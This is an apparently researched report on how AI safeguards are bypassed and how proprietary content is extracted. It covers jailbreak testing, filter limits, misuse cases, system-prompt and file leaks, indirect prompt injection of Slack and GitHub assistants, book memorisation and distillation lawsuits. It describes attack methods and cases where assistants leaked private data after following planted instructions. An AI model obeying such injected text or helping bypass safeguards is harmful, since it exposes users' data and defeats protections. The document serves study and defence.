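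Four private firms then attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI, which had privileged access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks in its own searches that got the model to help develop software exploits. It added protections against them, but says some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make attackers need "considerable time and effort" to find one.

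A single figure for a model is a poor guide to the safety of the product, as tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, show. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) covers several versions of the same model with different safeguards. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The classifiers had compensated for a weakness in the model's trained refusals, as layered safeguards are meant to, but they had also hidden it, so customers would have been relying on one layer where they thought they had two.

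Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate requests. In SecureBio's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor. But the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, which means it refused almost five times as many of them. The safeguards restrict security professionals much more. With its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that required writing a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to prove that a flaw is real. With special access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

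These figures show that the standard safeguards stop most people who simply ask. They are less dependable against a skilled attacker, whose chances depend heavily on how many times the attack has to succeed. If a filter misses 99 in 100 forbidden steps, and each step has an independent chance of being caught, an attack that needs one step will almost always work, while one that needs a hundred will get through without interruption only 37% of the time. OpenAI relies on this reasoning in biology, where it is less worried about a single bad answer because it believes an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. A blocked attacker can open another account and start again, so the provider also has to recognise people who return.

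### What theory rules out

Mathematical results support the expectation that some bypasses will always exist. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can catch every harmful prompt. A user can disguise a request so that uncovering its meaning takes more computation than the filter can do but no more than the model can, and the filter then cannot distinguish it from a harmless request. Ball and colleagues also showed that filters that check outputs face a similar computational limit.

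The proof assumes that certain problems in cryptography are hard to solve, which most cryptographers accept. It also assumes a model that can uncover the disguised request and will then act on it. The proof doesn't show how often such prompts occur or how hard they are to write for a commercial model, so a filter can still be useful even if some prompts are proven to get past it.

The result also covers only filters outside the model. Providers have started using filters such as Anthropic's probe and OpenAI's similar activation classifiers, which read numbers that the main model has already computed and so benefit from its extra power. The proof doesn't apply to these filters, though that doesn't guarantee that they work. A provider that reviews conversations afterwards can also use more computation on a suspicious prompt than a filter that has to decide in a second, but by then the user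 has the answer.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov, Gal and colleagues, 2023) describes a more practical limit. A user can obtain forbidden information by asking several permitted questions and combining the answers, and a filter that checks each answer separately won't catch this. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov and other colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much a set of answers reveals about the forbidden subject, and shows that a provider can limit this leakage only by giving less useful answers to everyone.

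This argument assumes that the user knows how to divide the problem into parts and put the results together. A trained chemist may be able to, but a novice, whom a model would help most, often doesn't know which questions to ask. Filters therefore protect best against unskilled people. OpenAI includes work split across sessions, accounts and tools in its list of threats. A provider can detect more of this work by connecting the pieces, but that requires monitoring its customers more closely.

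### People who got through

Documented cases show that bypassing leads to harm, but they differ in how much the bypass contributed. Microsoft gave one of the fullest accounts in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025), which describes its lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Members of the group used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI service, altered what the service would produce, and sold access. Buyers made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities and others.

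Those pictures harmed the people shown in them, which the safeguards were meant to prevent. But the buyers could have made similar images with open-weight image generators, which were already easy to find. The bypass probably gave them better pictures with less trouble, while the stolen accounts let them avoid paying and hid their identities. The group's sales depended on the bypass, since nobody would have paid for access to a service that blocked such images.

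In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken its coding tool and used it against about thirty organisations. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. A state-sponsored group presumably already had people who could break into networks, so it mainly gained speed and the ability to attack many targets with few staff, which is a serious gain. The model also made some things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

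In a case from Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, a criminal with few technical skills used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the criminal could not have built the core parts without help, so Claude supplied a missing ability rather than only speeding up the work. It is less clear how far the criminal had to bypass Claude's safeguards, rather than request pieces that each looked harmless.

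OpenAI's October 2025 report was more reassuring about the groups the company had caught. OpenAI said they "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and hadn't gained new offensive abilities from its models. When the models refused their direct requests, some criminals asked for ordinary building blocks of code and put them together themselves, much as Glukhov and colleagues had predicted. They didn't need to get past the filter, because each of these requests was acceptable.

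All these reports come from companies and cover only the people they detected. The companies have reasons both to show that they catch criminals and to play down how much their products helped those criminals. The reports also describe the models of 2025, none of which could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy. Even if OpenAI was right then that attackers gained speed but no new abilities, that may no longer be true, because a model that can break into networks on its own would greatly help a criminal who has never done it.

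### What open-weight models change

If a criminal can download an equally capable model, bypassing a commercial filter adds little beyond convenience. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is cheap, according to the AI Security Institute. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded, and a ban on circumvention has no practical effect on how those copies are used.

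The AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the new gap also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, anyone could download a comparable model between January and April 2027. This projection is rough, and the Institute warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

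The open-weight argument is therefore strongest for abilities that open models already have. A filter that stops a commercial model from writing scam emails protects almost nobody, because free models have been able to write convincing ones for years. When a commercial model can do something that no open model can, its filter is one of the few things keeping that ability from the public. A dangerous bypass may become nearly pointless within a year if open models gain the same ability.

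Delaying misuse is still useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of an ability and criminals getting practical use of it. During that time, software companies can fix flaws, hospitals can improve their security, and governments can pass rules. A few months is a short time to secure a hospital network, but it is long enough to fix specific flaws that a model has found. OpenAI, for example, told the developers of a browser and an operating system about the flaws that GPT-6 Astra had found in their software.

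The delay could grow if developers kept dangerous knowledge out of open models from the start. The institute has seen early evidence that removing certain material from the training data can stop a model from learning harmful skills while letting it learn useful ones, but it isn't clear how precisely the two can be separated. The approach also depends on every developer of a powerful open model choosing to use it.

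The evidence so far suggests that filters on the leading models stop most casual attempts to bypass them, slow down experts, and restrict access to some abilities that criminals can't yet get elsewhere. This is enough to justify a rule against bypassing filters where the stakes are high, as with biological weapons and attacks on networks. It is a much weaker reason to enforce the rule as strictly against someone who gets a model to swear.

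### The figures that are missing

Providers hold most of the data that could settle the dispute. They could publish how many accounts try to bypass a safeguard each month, how many get forbidden content, on which subjects, and how many of those go on to attempt something harmful. Anthropic doesn't break down its total number of bans by cause, and OpenAI gives no numbers for bans or police referrals in its April 2026 statement on violence. Even a random sample of a few thousand bypass attempts, reviewed confidentially by outsiders, would give a better idea of the risk than a collection of the worst cases.

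Tests of safeguards would also be more informative if they measured whole tasks. The AI Security Institute could repeat the Zero Energy exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra's production safeguards on, giving skilled attackers a fixed number of hours to get past them and keep the model working until it had broken in. That would test the strength of the filter and the usefulness of a bypassed model together, which researchers now mostly measure separately.

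For each case of real misuse, investigators could also give the same tasks to the best open-weight model available when the misuse occurred. If the open model did just as well, the bypass added little to what the offender could already do. If it failed, investigators could measure directly what the safeguard had been protecting and how many months passed before an open model caught up.

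## How much proprietary content prompts can extract

Researchers can measure extraction more directly than the harm from a bypassed filter, but only if they have the original text to compare with the model's output, and that text is hard to get. A model asked for its hidden instructions or a confidential file may produce a plausible fake, and a user who has never seen the real text can't tell. In the most reliable studies, researchers therefore plant a secret themselves or find another way to get the real text.

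### Hidden instructions in live apps

In November 2023 OpenAI began letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing a system prompt and attaching files. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023), published the same month, found that prompts could extract both the system prompt and the files from most of the GPTs it tested.

More recent apps do little better. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 apps on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and services from ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Of the 1,200 apps, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across platforms.

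Yang and colleagues asked an app's developer whether the extracted text was genuine when they could reach one. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times and counted a leak only if at least seven answers agreed in substance and two researchers, reading the logs separately, both judged it real. Agreement between answers doesn't prove the text is genuine, as a developer's confirmation does, because a model can give the same wrong description every time.

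Every leaked prompt contained the app's working rules, which Yang and colleagues say were detailed enough for someone to clone the app. Few contained anything more sensitive. About 5% revealed how the app used its tools, 4.7% included private documents or similar material, and 2.9% gave personal details of the developer, such as a home address. Another 1.6%, or about 17 apps, exposed passwords, keys or other credentials. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a mapping service, which a stranger could have used at the developer's expense. Most operators in this sample had therefore followed OWASP's advice to keep passwords out of the prompt, and their risk was losing the work that went into the instructions.

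All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem medium severity and paid bounties, while the other four didn't rate it.

### Why an instruction to keep the secret often fails

About 52% of the leaking apps had told the model not to reveal its instructions. The 136 apps that didn't leak may have done so more often, so this figure doesn't prove that the instruction is useless. But a controlled test suggests that it helps only a little. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models a known system prompt and scored how closely the extracted text matched its meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average score from 0.72 to 0.68. A long instruction describing the known types of attack lowered it to 0.59, which means the extracted text still kept much of the prompt's meaning.

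Yang and colleagues traced the failure to the way a model weighs the text it has received. As it writes each word, the model gives every earlier word a score, then converts the scores into shares of attention, which determine how strongly each word affects what comes next. The conversion uses an exponential function, so a small lead in the scores becomes a larger lead in attention. Yang and colleagues approximate the ratio between the attention on the attacker's request and the attention on the protective instruction as

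(n₁ / n₂) × e^(s₁ − s₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of words in the request and the instruction with scores of zero or more, and s₁ and s₂ are the average scores of those words. If the numbers are equal, a lead of one point gives the request about 2.7 times as much attention, and a lead of two points gives it about 7.4 times as much. In successful attacks, attention moved from the instruction to the request early in the answer. Yang and colleagues observed this in fairly small open-weight models, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

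Yang and colleagues also compared seven existing defences. Those that only changed the wording of the prompt kept the apps useful but stopped few leaks, while stronger ones made the apps less useful. Their own defence adds a short series of learned numbers after the protective instruction to keep the model's attention on it. It stopped leaks as well as the best earlier defences, and the apps were over 33% more usable on average. However, it requires access to the model's weights, so a small business that builds a GPT can't add it without the platform's help.

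### Real instructions and invented ones

In *Just Ask*, Zheng and colleagues report a 100% success rate at extracting system prompts from 41 models. They counted an extraction as successful if a model's answers to different requests agreed closely enough with each other, so the rate doesn't prove that every system prompt is vulnerable. Only 2% of the results, from a single model, reproduced a prompt word for word. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% contained little beyond the model's name and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

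The models Zheng and colleagues tested may have had no hidden prompts to extract. The team reached them directly through OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models through one API. No shop or telephone company had written instructions for them, though the provider or OpenRouter might have added some. A model trained to be helpful and honest will probably describe itself that way however someone phrases the question, so its answers will agree even without a hidden prompt. Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer, which is another reason to distrust what models report about themselves.

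The results were more convincing when Zheng and colleagues could compare the extracted text with a prompt from another source. Their text from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity to the prompt that xAI had published. Their text for part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 0.94 against a prompt that someone else had recovered from the software. The average across five live coding and search assistants was 0.70. These scores measure similarity of meaning, so a high score doesn't prove that the wording is right. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that for models without a published prompt, their method measures "agreement across attempts rather than accuracy".

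Public collections of leaked prompts may also contain inauthentic texts. In *AISPA*, an audit of how AI products treat their users, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the prompts of 88 products from six such collections, which mix leaked and officially published prompts. They asked the maintainers how they had obtained the texts, and compared versions of the same product's prompt from different collections. A close match makes a prompt more credible, though two collections may have copied the same source.

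If the texts are genuine, operators have more to lose, because the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in late 2025. Users also have more reason to read the prompts, because Lin and colleagues found that 34 of the 88 products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests, such as never to admit to being an AI model.

### Planted secrets

Planting a secret in a system prompt lets researchers be sure that what they extract is authentic. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random code of 16 letters and digits in a system prompt and instructed each model never to reveal it. An AI agent guided by a researcher then tried to extract the code. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so a model that gave the right one hadn't guessed it.

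The researchers took their list of 363 models from OpenRouter in October 2026. The agent obtained the code from 296 of them and failed with 50. It couldn't test the other 17, some of which handled only audio or were no longer available.

The newest general-purpose Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models tested all kept the code. Older versions generally did worse, although GPT-5 kept the code and the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 leaked it. Recent Chinese models also leaked it, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also powered the attacking agent. After extracting codes from the easier models, the agent held roughly 2,700 more conversations, mostly with models that had not yet leaked, and got one more code. This is good evidence that the remaining models are harder to extract from, although Serpa and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove them secure.

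The overall rate gives an obscure role-playing model the same weight as GPT-6 Astra, so it describes OpenRouter's catalogue better than it describes the models most people use. The code was also meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number.

The test counted only leaks of the complete code, but models can also leak part of a secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, yet the researchers could partly infer the number from the models' other output.

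| Study | What it tested | What counted as a leak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 live apps | Confirmation by the developer, or consistent answers that two researchers judged real | 81% to 93.5% of apps, depending on the platform |
| Zheng and colleagues | 41 models | Answers that agreed with each other | All 41 models |
| Serpa and colleagues | 363 models | The exact planted code | 296 models |
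| *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* | Eight models | The secret number in reply to a direct request | None in 160 requests |

Zheng and colleagues, who ran their tests in January 2026, concluded that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". The October results suggest that this is too strong a claim for the best models, at least when the secret is short. An operator that uses an older or cheaper model should still assume that a determined user can read its prompt.

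### Files and company data

Connected documents are often more valuable than the instructions, and how easily they leak depends heavily on the app's design. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied files attached to custom GPTs. About 24% of the 651,022 GPTs in their July 2024 data had files. They then tested 450 of these GPTs, chosen at random. They could download original files from 284 of the 296 that had OpenAI's tool for running code switched on, but from none of the 154 that had it switched off.

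OpenAI meant to let only a GPT's builder download its files, but the permission check failed when the code tool was on. A prompt triggered the leak, but the fault was in access control, so OpenAI could fix it without making the model better at refusing. Even without a special prompt, OpenAI's servers sent the names of the attached files to the user's computer as part of normal traffic, along with the contents of about 55% of the files in the sample. Shen and colleagues reported the problems to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report.

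That traffic also gave them the true file names, so they could check the GPTs' answers. When they asked GPTs to list their files, the answers were 84% accurate with the code tool on and 65% with it off. Some GPTs listed only some of their files, and some invented files. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,000 GPTs that reported a 41.2% success rate for extracting files by prompt. That study didn't check the results against the true file names, so it may have counted invented files as leaks.

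Shen and colleagues reviewed 566 of the PDFs they had downloaded and classed 163 as infringing copyright. These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, a listed company's internal forms, and training material for professional exams that cost more than $2,000. The publishers would presumably complain first about whoever uploaded the books to a public GPT. A ban on extraction therefore sometimes protects a builder who had no right to the files.

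Leaks from workplace assistants can involve more sensitive data. Serpa and colleagues list two cases. In 2024 a message planted in a public Slack channel made the workplace chat service's AI assistant leak data from a victim's private channels. In 2025 a developer asked an AI assistant to review the open issues on a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One issue contained planted instructions, and the assistant published data from the developer's private files. Both were indirect prompt injections. The person who plants the text in such an attack may not have an account with the provider, in which case the provider's usage policy doesn't bind them.

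Serpa and colleagues don't mention whether criminals ever exploited either flaw. The two cases prove that such leaks are possible, but each concerns one product, and neither shows how common leaks are. The rate for custom GPTs can't be applied to a hospital's or a bank's assistant, which may check each user's permissions before the model sees a file. If it doesn't, a stranger could obtain a patient's record with the right prompt.

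### Books that models have memorised

The strongest evidence for extraction comes from famous books, because anyone with a copy can check the output. In August and September 2025, researchers tried to get four commercial models to reproduce thirteen books, eleven of them still under copyright in the United States. They supplied a short passage from each book and measured how much of the rest they could recover.

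Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book that the model's output matches in long blocks. Software first looks for identical runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only blocks of at least 100 words. The recall is

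m / B

where m is the number of matching words in those blocks and B is the number of words in the book. The words in the gaps don't count towards m. The measure is strict, since it also ignores passages that the model reproduces out of order. A paraphrase of the plot scores nothing.

The table shows the results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

| Model | Jailbreak needed to start? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the run |
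|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Even the 4.0% for GPT-4.1 comes to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of George Orwell's *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a control, the researchers tried to extract a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it, and failed with all of them. They concluded that the long matches came from training data, which seems right because a model couldn't produce 9,000 words of somebody else's novel by chance.

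The table does not rank the models fairly. The researchers adjusted the settings separately for each one, partly to avoid filters that stop long copyrighted passages, and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. A more intensive attempt on GPT-4.1 recovered more, so the model's low figure in the table may reflect better refusals rather than less memorisation. Newer models have replaced all four, and these results don't show how much text the replacements would reveal.

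The thirteen books aren't typical either, because the researchers chose most of them knowing that an open-weight model had memorised them. The initial test failed on every model for Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. Recall of *A Game of Thrones* was zero with GPT-4.1 and 1.3% with Grok 3, which is still about 3,700 words because the book is so long. An author whose novel sold a few thousand copies has much less reason than J. K. Rowling to worry about recitation.

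Few readers would pay $120 and send hundreds of requests to get an imperfect copy of a book they could buy for less. The results matter more as evidence that the models contain the text, which courts may consider important even if nobody uses chatbots to pirate novels.

### When fine-tuning brings the text back

A later experiment recovered text from many more books, but it involved changing the models. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, training them further on examples that taught them to expand a plot summary into a full passage. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other copyrighted books, and reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of the books.

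These percentages aren't comparable with near-verbatim recall. Liu and colleagues generated 100 answers for each passage and counted a word of the book as reproduced if it fell within a matching run of at least five words in any answer. Common five-word phrases can match by chance, but control tests showed that chance matches alone would have scored much lower. Models trained on one novelist, Haruki Murakami, and tested on books by others scored 48.5% on average. Runs of five to nine words accounted for about three-quarters of that score, and runs of 50 or more for only 5.6% of it, or roughly 3% of an average book.

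Famous books again scored much higher than average. GPT-4o scored 91.9% on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book. For *The Hunger Games*, the two figures were 79.2% and 43.6%. The longest run in the study was over 460 words.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% on the same loose measure and never produced a matching run of more than 26 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami, whereas fine-tuning on computer-written stories recovered very little. Woolf's and Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *Coraline*, so the models must already have stored it. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, showed the same pattern. It reproduced a lot of text before it was trained to follow instructions and almost none afterward, but fine-tuning restored most of it.

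This method requires fine-tuning, which alters the model's weights, so it isn't extraction by prompt alone. An ordinary ChatGPT user can't do that, and a provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples or refuse the job. But a company that builds a writing assistant might fine-tune a model on novels for a good reason and end up with one that reproduces other people's books. A rule against extraction wouldn't stop this, since nobody would be trying to extract anything. The provider is better placed to prevent it, by filtering the output or training on fewer copies of the same book.

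### How much of a model's ability a rival can copy

The abilities that prompts extract are much harder to measure, because there is no text to compare with the original. When a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the new model's skill came from those answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The table gives Anthropic's figures, with approximate shares of the total.

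| Developer | Exchanges | Share | What they sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and tool use by agents |

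DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for most of them. The case against MiniMax is the most specific. Anthropic says it noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In the other two cases, Anthropic relied mainly on data about the requests, which it says it traced to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms in some cases.

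If these details are accurate, they are strong evidence that the companies used Claude on a large scale. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying data, and its account includes no reply from the accused. It also competes with all three and uses the episode to argue for the export controls it already supported. The exact count is less certain than the attribution. Anthropic says that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but it doesn't explain how it separated the two when counting.

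Elon Musk's testimony about xAI is better evidence that companies distill their rivals' models, but he did not indicate how much this had helped xAI.

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it gives no measurement to support this. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped either. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion, a small fraction of the trillions that developers use for initial training. However, developers usually use a stronger model's answers in the later stages, where a much smaller amount of good material can make a large difference, especially in a narrow skill such as coding. Anthropic's figures therefore don't show whether the copying saved MiniMax a few weeks of work or months.

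The models' mistakes about their own origins are weak evidence of copying. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, eleven models named the wrong developer, and five of them named OpenAI. They take this as a sign that text from leading models got into the training data. That is plausible, but the web contains a lot of text copied from ChatGPT, so a model could learn to name OpenAI even if its developer never queried OpenAI's models.

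Some of the alleged campaigns also sought Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Unlike an extracted system prompt, this reasoning doesn't have to match the original to be useful, because an invented explanation that leads correctly to the right answer can still be good training material. Hiding the original reasoning therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

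### Tests that would settle more

A controlled training experiment could show how much distillation helps. Researchers would make two copies of a partly trained model, then train one on a stronger model's answers and the other on the best material available without them. If both used the same amount of computing power, the difference in skill would show what the answers had contributed. Researchers could repeat the test with 150,000 exchanges and with 13 million to see whether DeepSeek's alleged campaign could have mattered as much as MiniMax's. To test the accusations, Anthropic could show the account records to an independent reviewer, and the accused companies could show the same reviewer their training data.

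Companies could test workplace assistants by planting fake files that only certain staff may open, then asking testers with ordinary accounts to try to get them. Any leak would be easy to verify and would expose no one's real data. They could also put a harmless but realistic secret in the system prompt to see whether the newest models protect meaningful information as well as they protected a random code.

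The book experiment mainly needs to be repeated on current models, with the same settings and effort for each, and with obscure books as well as bestsellers. Providers could do this most easily, because they know which books they trained on and can switch off their own filters to measure how much text the models can reproduce without them. A result near zero with the filters off would reassure authors much more than the same result with them on.

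## Whether extraction by prompt is unlawful

An exact copy of a company's system prompt shows that somebody extracted it, but doesn't prove that the extraction was unlawful. Providers can forbid almost anything in their terms, but courts must apply statutes that mostly predate chatbots and don't mention prompts. OpenEvidence came closest to getting a ruling when it sued three competitors in 2025, but it dropped one case and settled the other two.

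### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts in February 2025. It accused Pathway of stealing trade secrets, misusing its computers, breaking its terms of use, circumventing copyright protection and competing unfairly. According to OpenEvidence, a Pathway co-founder who was also its chief medical officer registered in September 2024 with someone else's identification number, which belonged to a medical professional in Florida. OpenEvidence says he made dozens of requests for the system prompt that November, many of them disguised as medical questions. OpenEvidence's lawyers told Pathway to stop in December, and the complaint alleges that Pathway tried to get in again afterward.

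The complaint is much less specific about what Pathway obtained. It alleges that Pathway got some or all of the system prompt and used it to improve its own product, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client suspects but can't yet prove. OpenEvidence still asked the court to stop Pathway from selling anything derived from the information, and to make the company hand over its source code and internal messages for inspection.

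Pathway Medical asked the court in June to dismiss the case. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the company described the episode as a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept answering that the question was outside its scope. It said its chief medical officer had used his real name and, as a Canadian doctor, had no American identification number to give. It also accused OpenEvidence's staff of opening Pathway accounts with false credentials. OpenEvidence had left the chatbot's replies out of its complaint, which makes Pathway's version more plausible, because OpenEvidence would probably have mentioned any record of its chatbot reciting the system prompt.

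The court apparently never ruled on Pathway's request. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, which runs a telehealth platform, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence had already sued Doximity in June and planned to pursue the same allegations in that case, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence had also sued Veracity Health, the company behind Vera Health, for allegedly breaking its terms of service to obtain information. The companies settled that case about a week after the Pathway case ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

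The Doximity case lasted longer and became more hostile. OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's executives and employees had posed as doctors and used prompts to extract confidential information. Doximity denied this and sued in return. It accused OpenEvidence of spreading misinformation to damage Doximity and lure away its best employees, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat over medical AI*. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* reports that Doximity also told the court OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition".

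OpenEvidence later dropped its trade secret claim against Doximity but kept its claims for computer misuse, breach of contract and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense), according to 何 (2026) in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, a Taiwanese report based on coverage by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns allowed both companies' claims to go ahead.

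At this stage of an American lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case, so Stearns's decision was not a finding that Doximity had done anything wrong. OpenEvidence had alleged the use of false credentials as well as prompts, and the credentials alone might have been enough for the computer misuse claim to survive.

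OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. They were still exchanging evidence at the time, and 何 adds that OpenEvidence faced a deadline to produce important communications after a dispute over its messaging records. The companies asked the court to dismiss all their claims permanently, so OpenEvidence can't bring the same claims against Doximity again.

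### Trade secrets

Under American federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. To win a case, the owner must also show misappropriation, which usually means that someone acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it afterwards. Improper means include theft and misrepresentation, but the statute expressly excludes reverse engineering.

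Experts disagree about how much a system prompt is worth. OpenEvidence said its own was the product of years of investment and experiment. But in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, described such prompts as "a really thin layer of instructions" for customising an existing model. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI*, OpenEvidence's lead lawyer, Stephen Broome, argued that the law already protects "underlying computer code". The law does protect code, but a system prompt consists largely of ordinary language, and describing it as code doesn't show that it is valuable.

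A court would have to read the prompt itself. An instruction to be accurate and cite recent studies would be worth almost nothing, while a tested method for weighing conflicting medical trials might be worth a lot. Pathway Medical's first objection was that OpenEvidence had called its prompt a blueprint, a brain and a crown jewel, but hadn't shown it to the court, even confidentially, or explained which parts deserved protection.

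OpenEvidence had a better argument on reasonable measures. It said it encrypted its code, made employees sign confidentiality agreements, let only a handful of them see the prompt, and trained its model to resist extraction. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg Law that a court will eventually find that a model's maker did enough, even if somebody clever can still get around its defences. Camilla Hrdy of Rutgers University thought a contract clause alone wouldn't be enough. She said that if a company forbids reverse engineering but releases to the public an AI that easily reveals its instructions, those instructions shouldn't really be a trade secret.

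Most of the live apps that Yang and colleagues tested leaked their prompts, so a defendant could argue that such prompts are easy to find out and therefore not secret. But an operator that pays for one of the newest models, which resisted extraction in the tests by Serpa and colleagues, can more plausibly claim to have guarded its instructions than one that uses a cheap model known to leak. The same prompt might therefore be a trade secret in one app but not in another.

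Sharing a secret with an AI provider can also endanger its trade secret protection. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a series of articles by Sarah Tishler, a partner at the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a case from January 2026. A woman who had developed her ideas in ChatGPT sued OpenAI for taking them. The court dismissed her trade secret claim because she had voluntarily disclosed the ideas to OpenAI, even though OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output. Operators also have to send their system prompts to the provider, but Tishler considers disclosure under a business contract with confidentiality terms much easier to defend.

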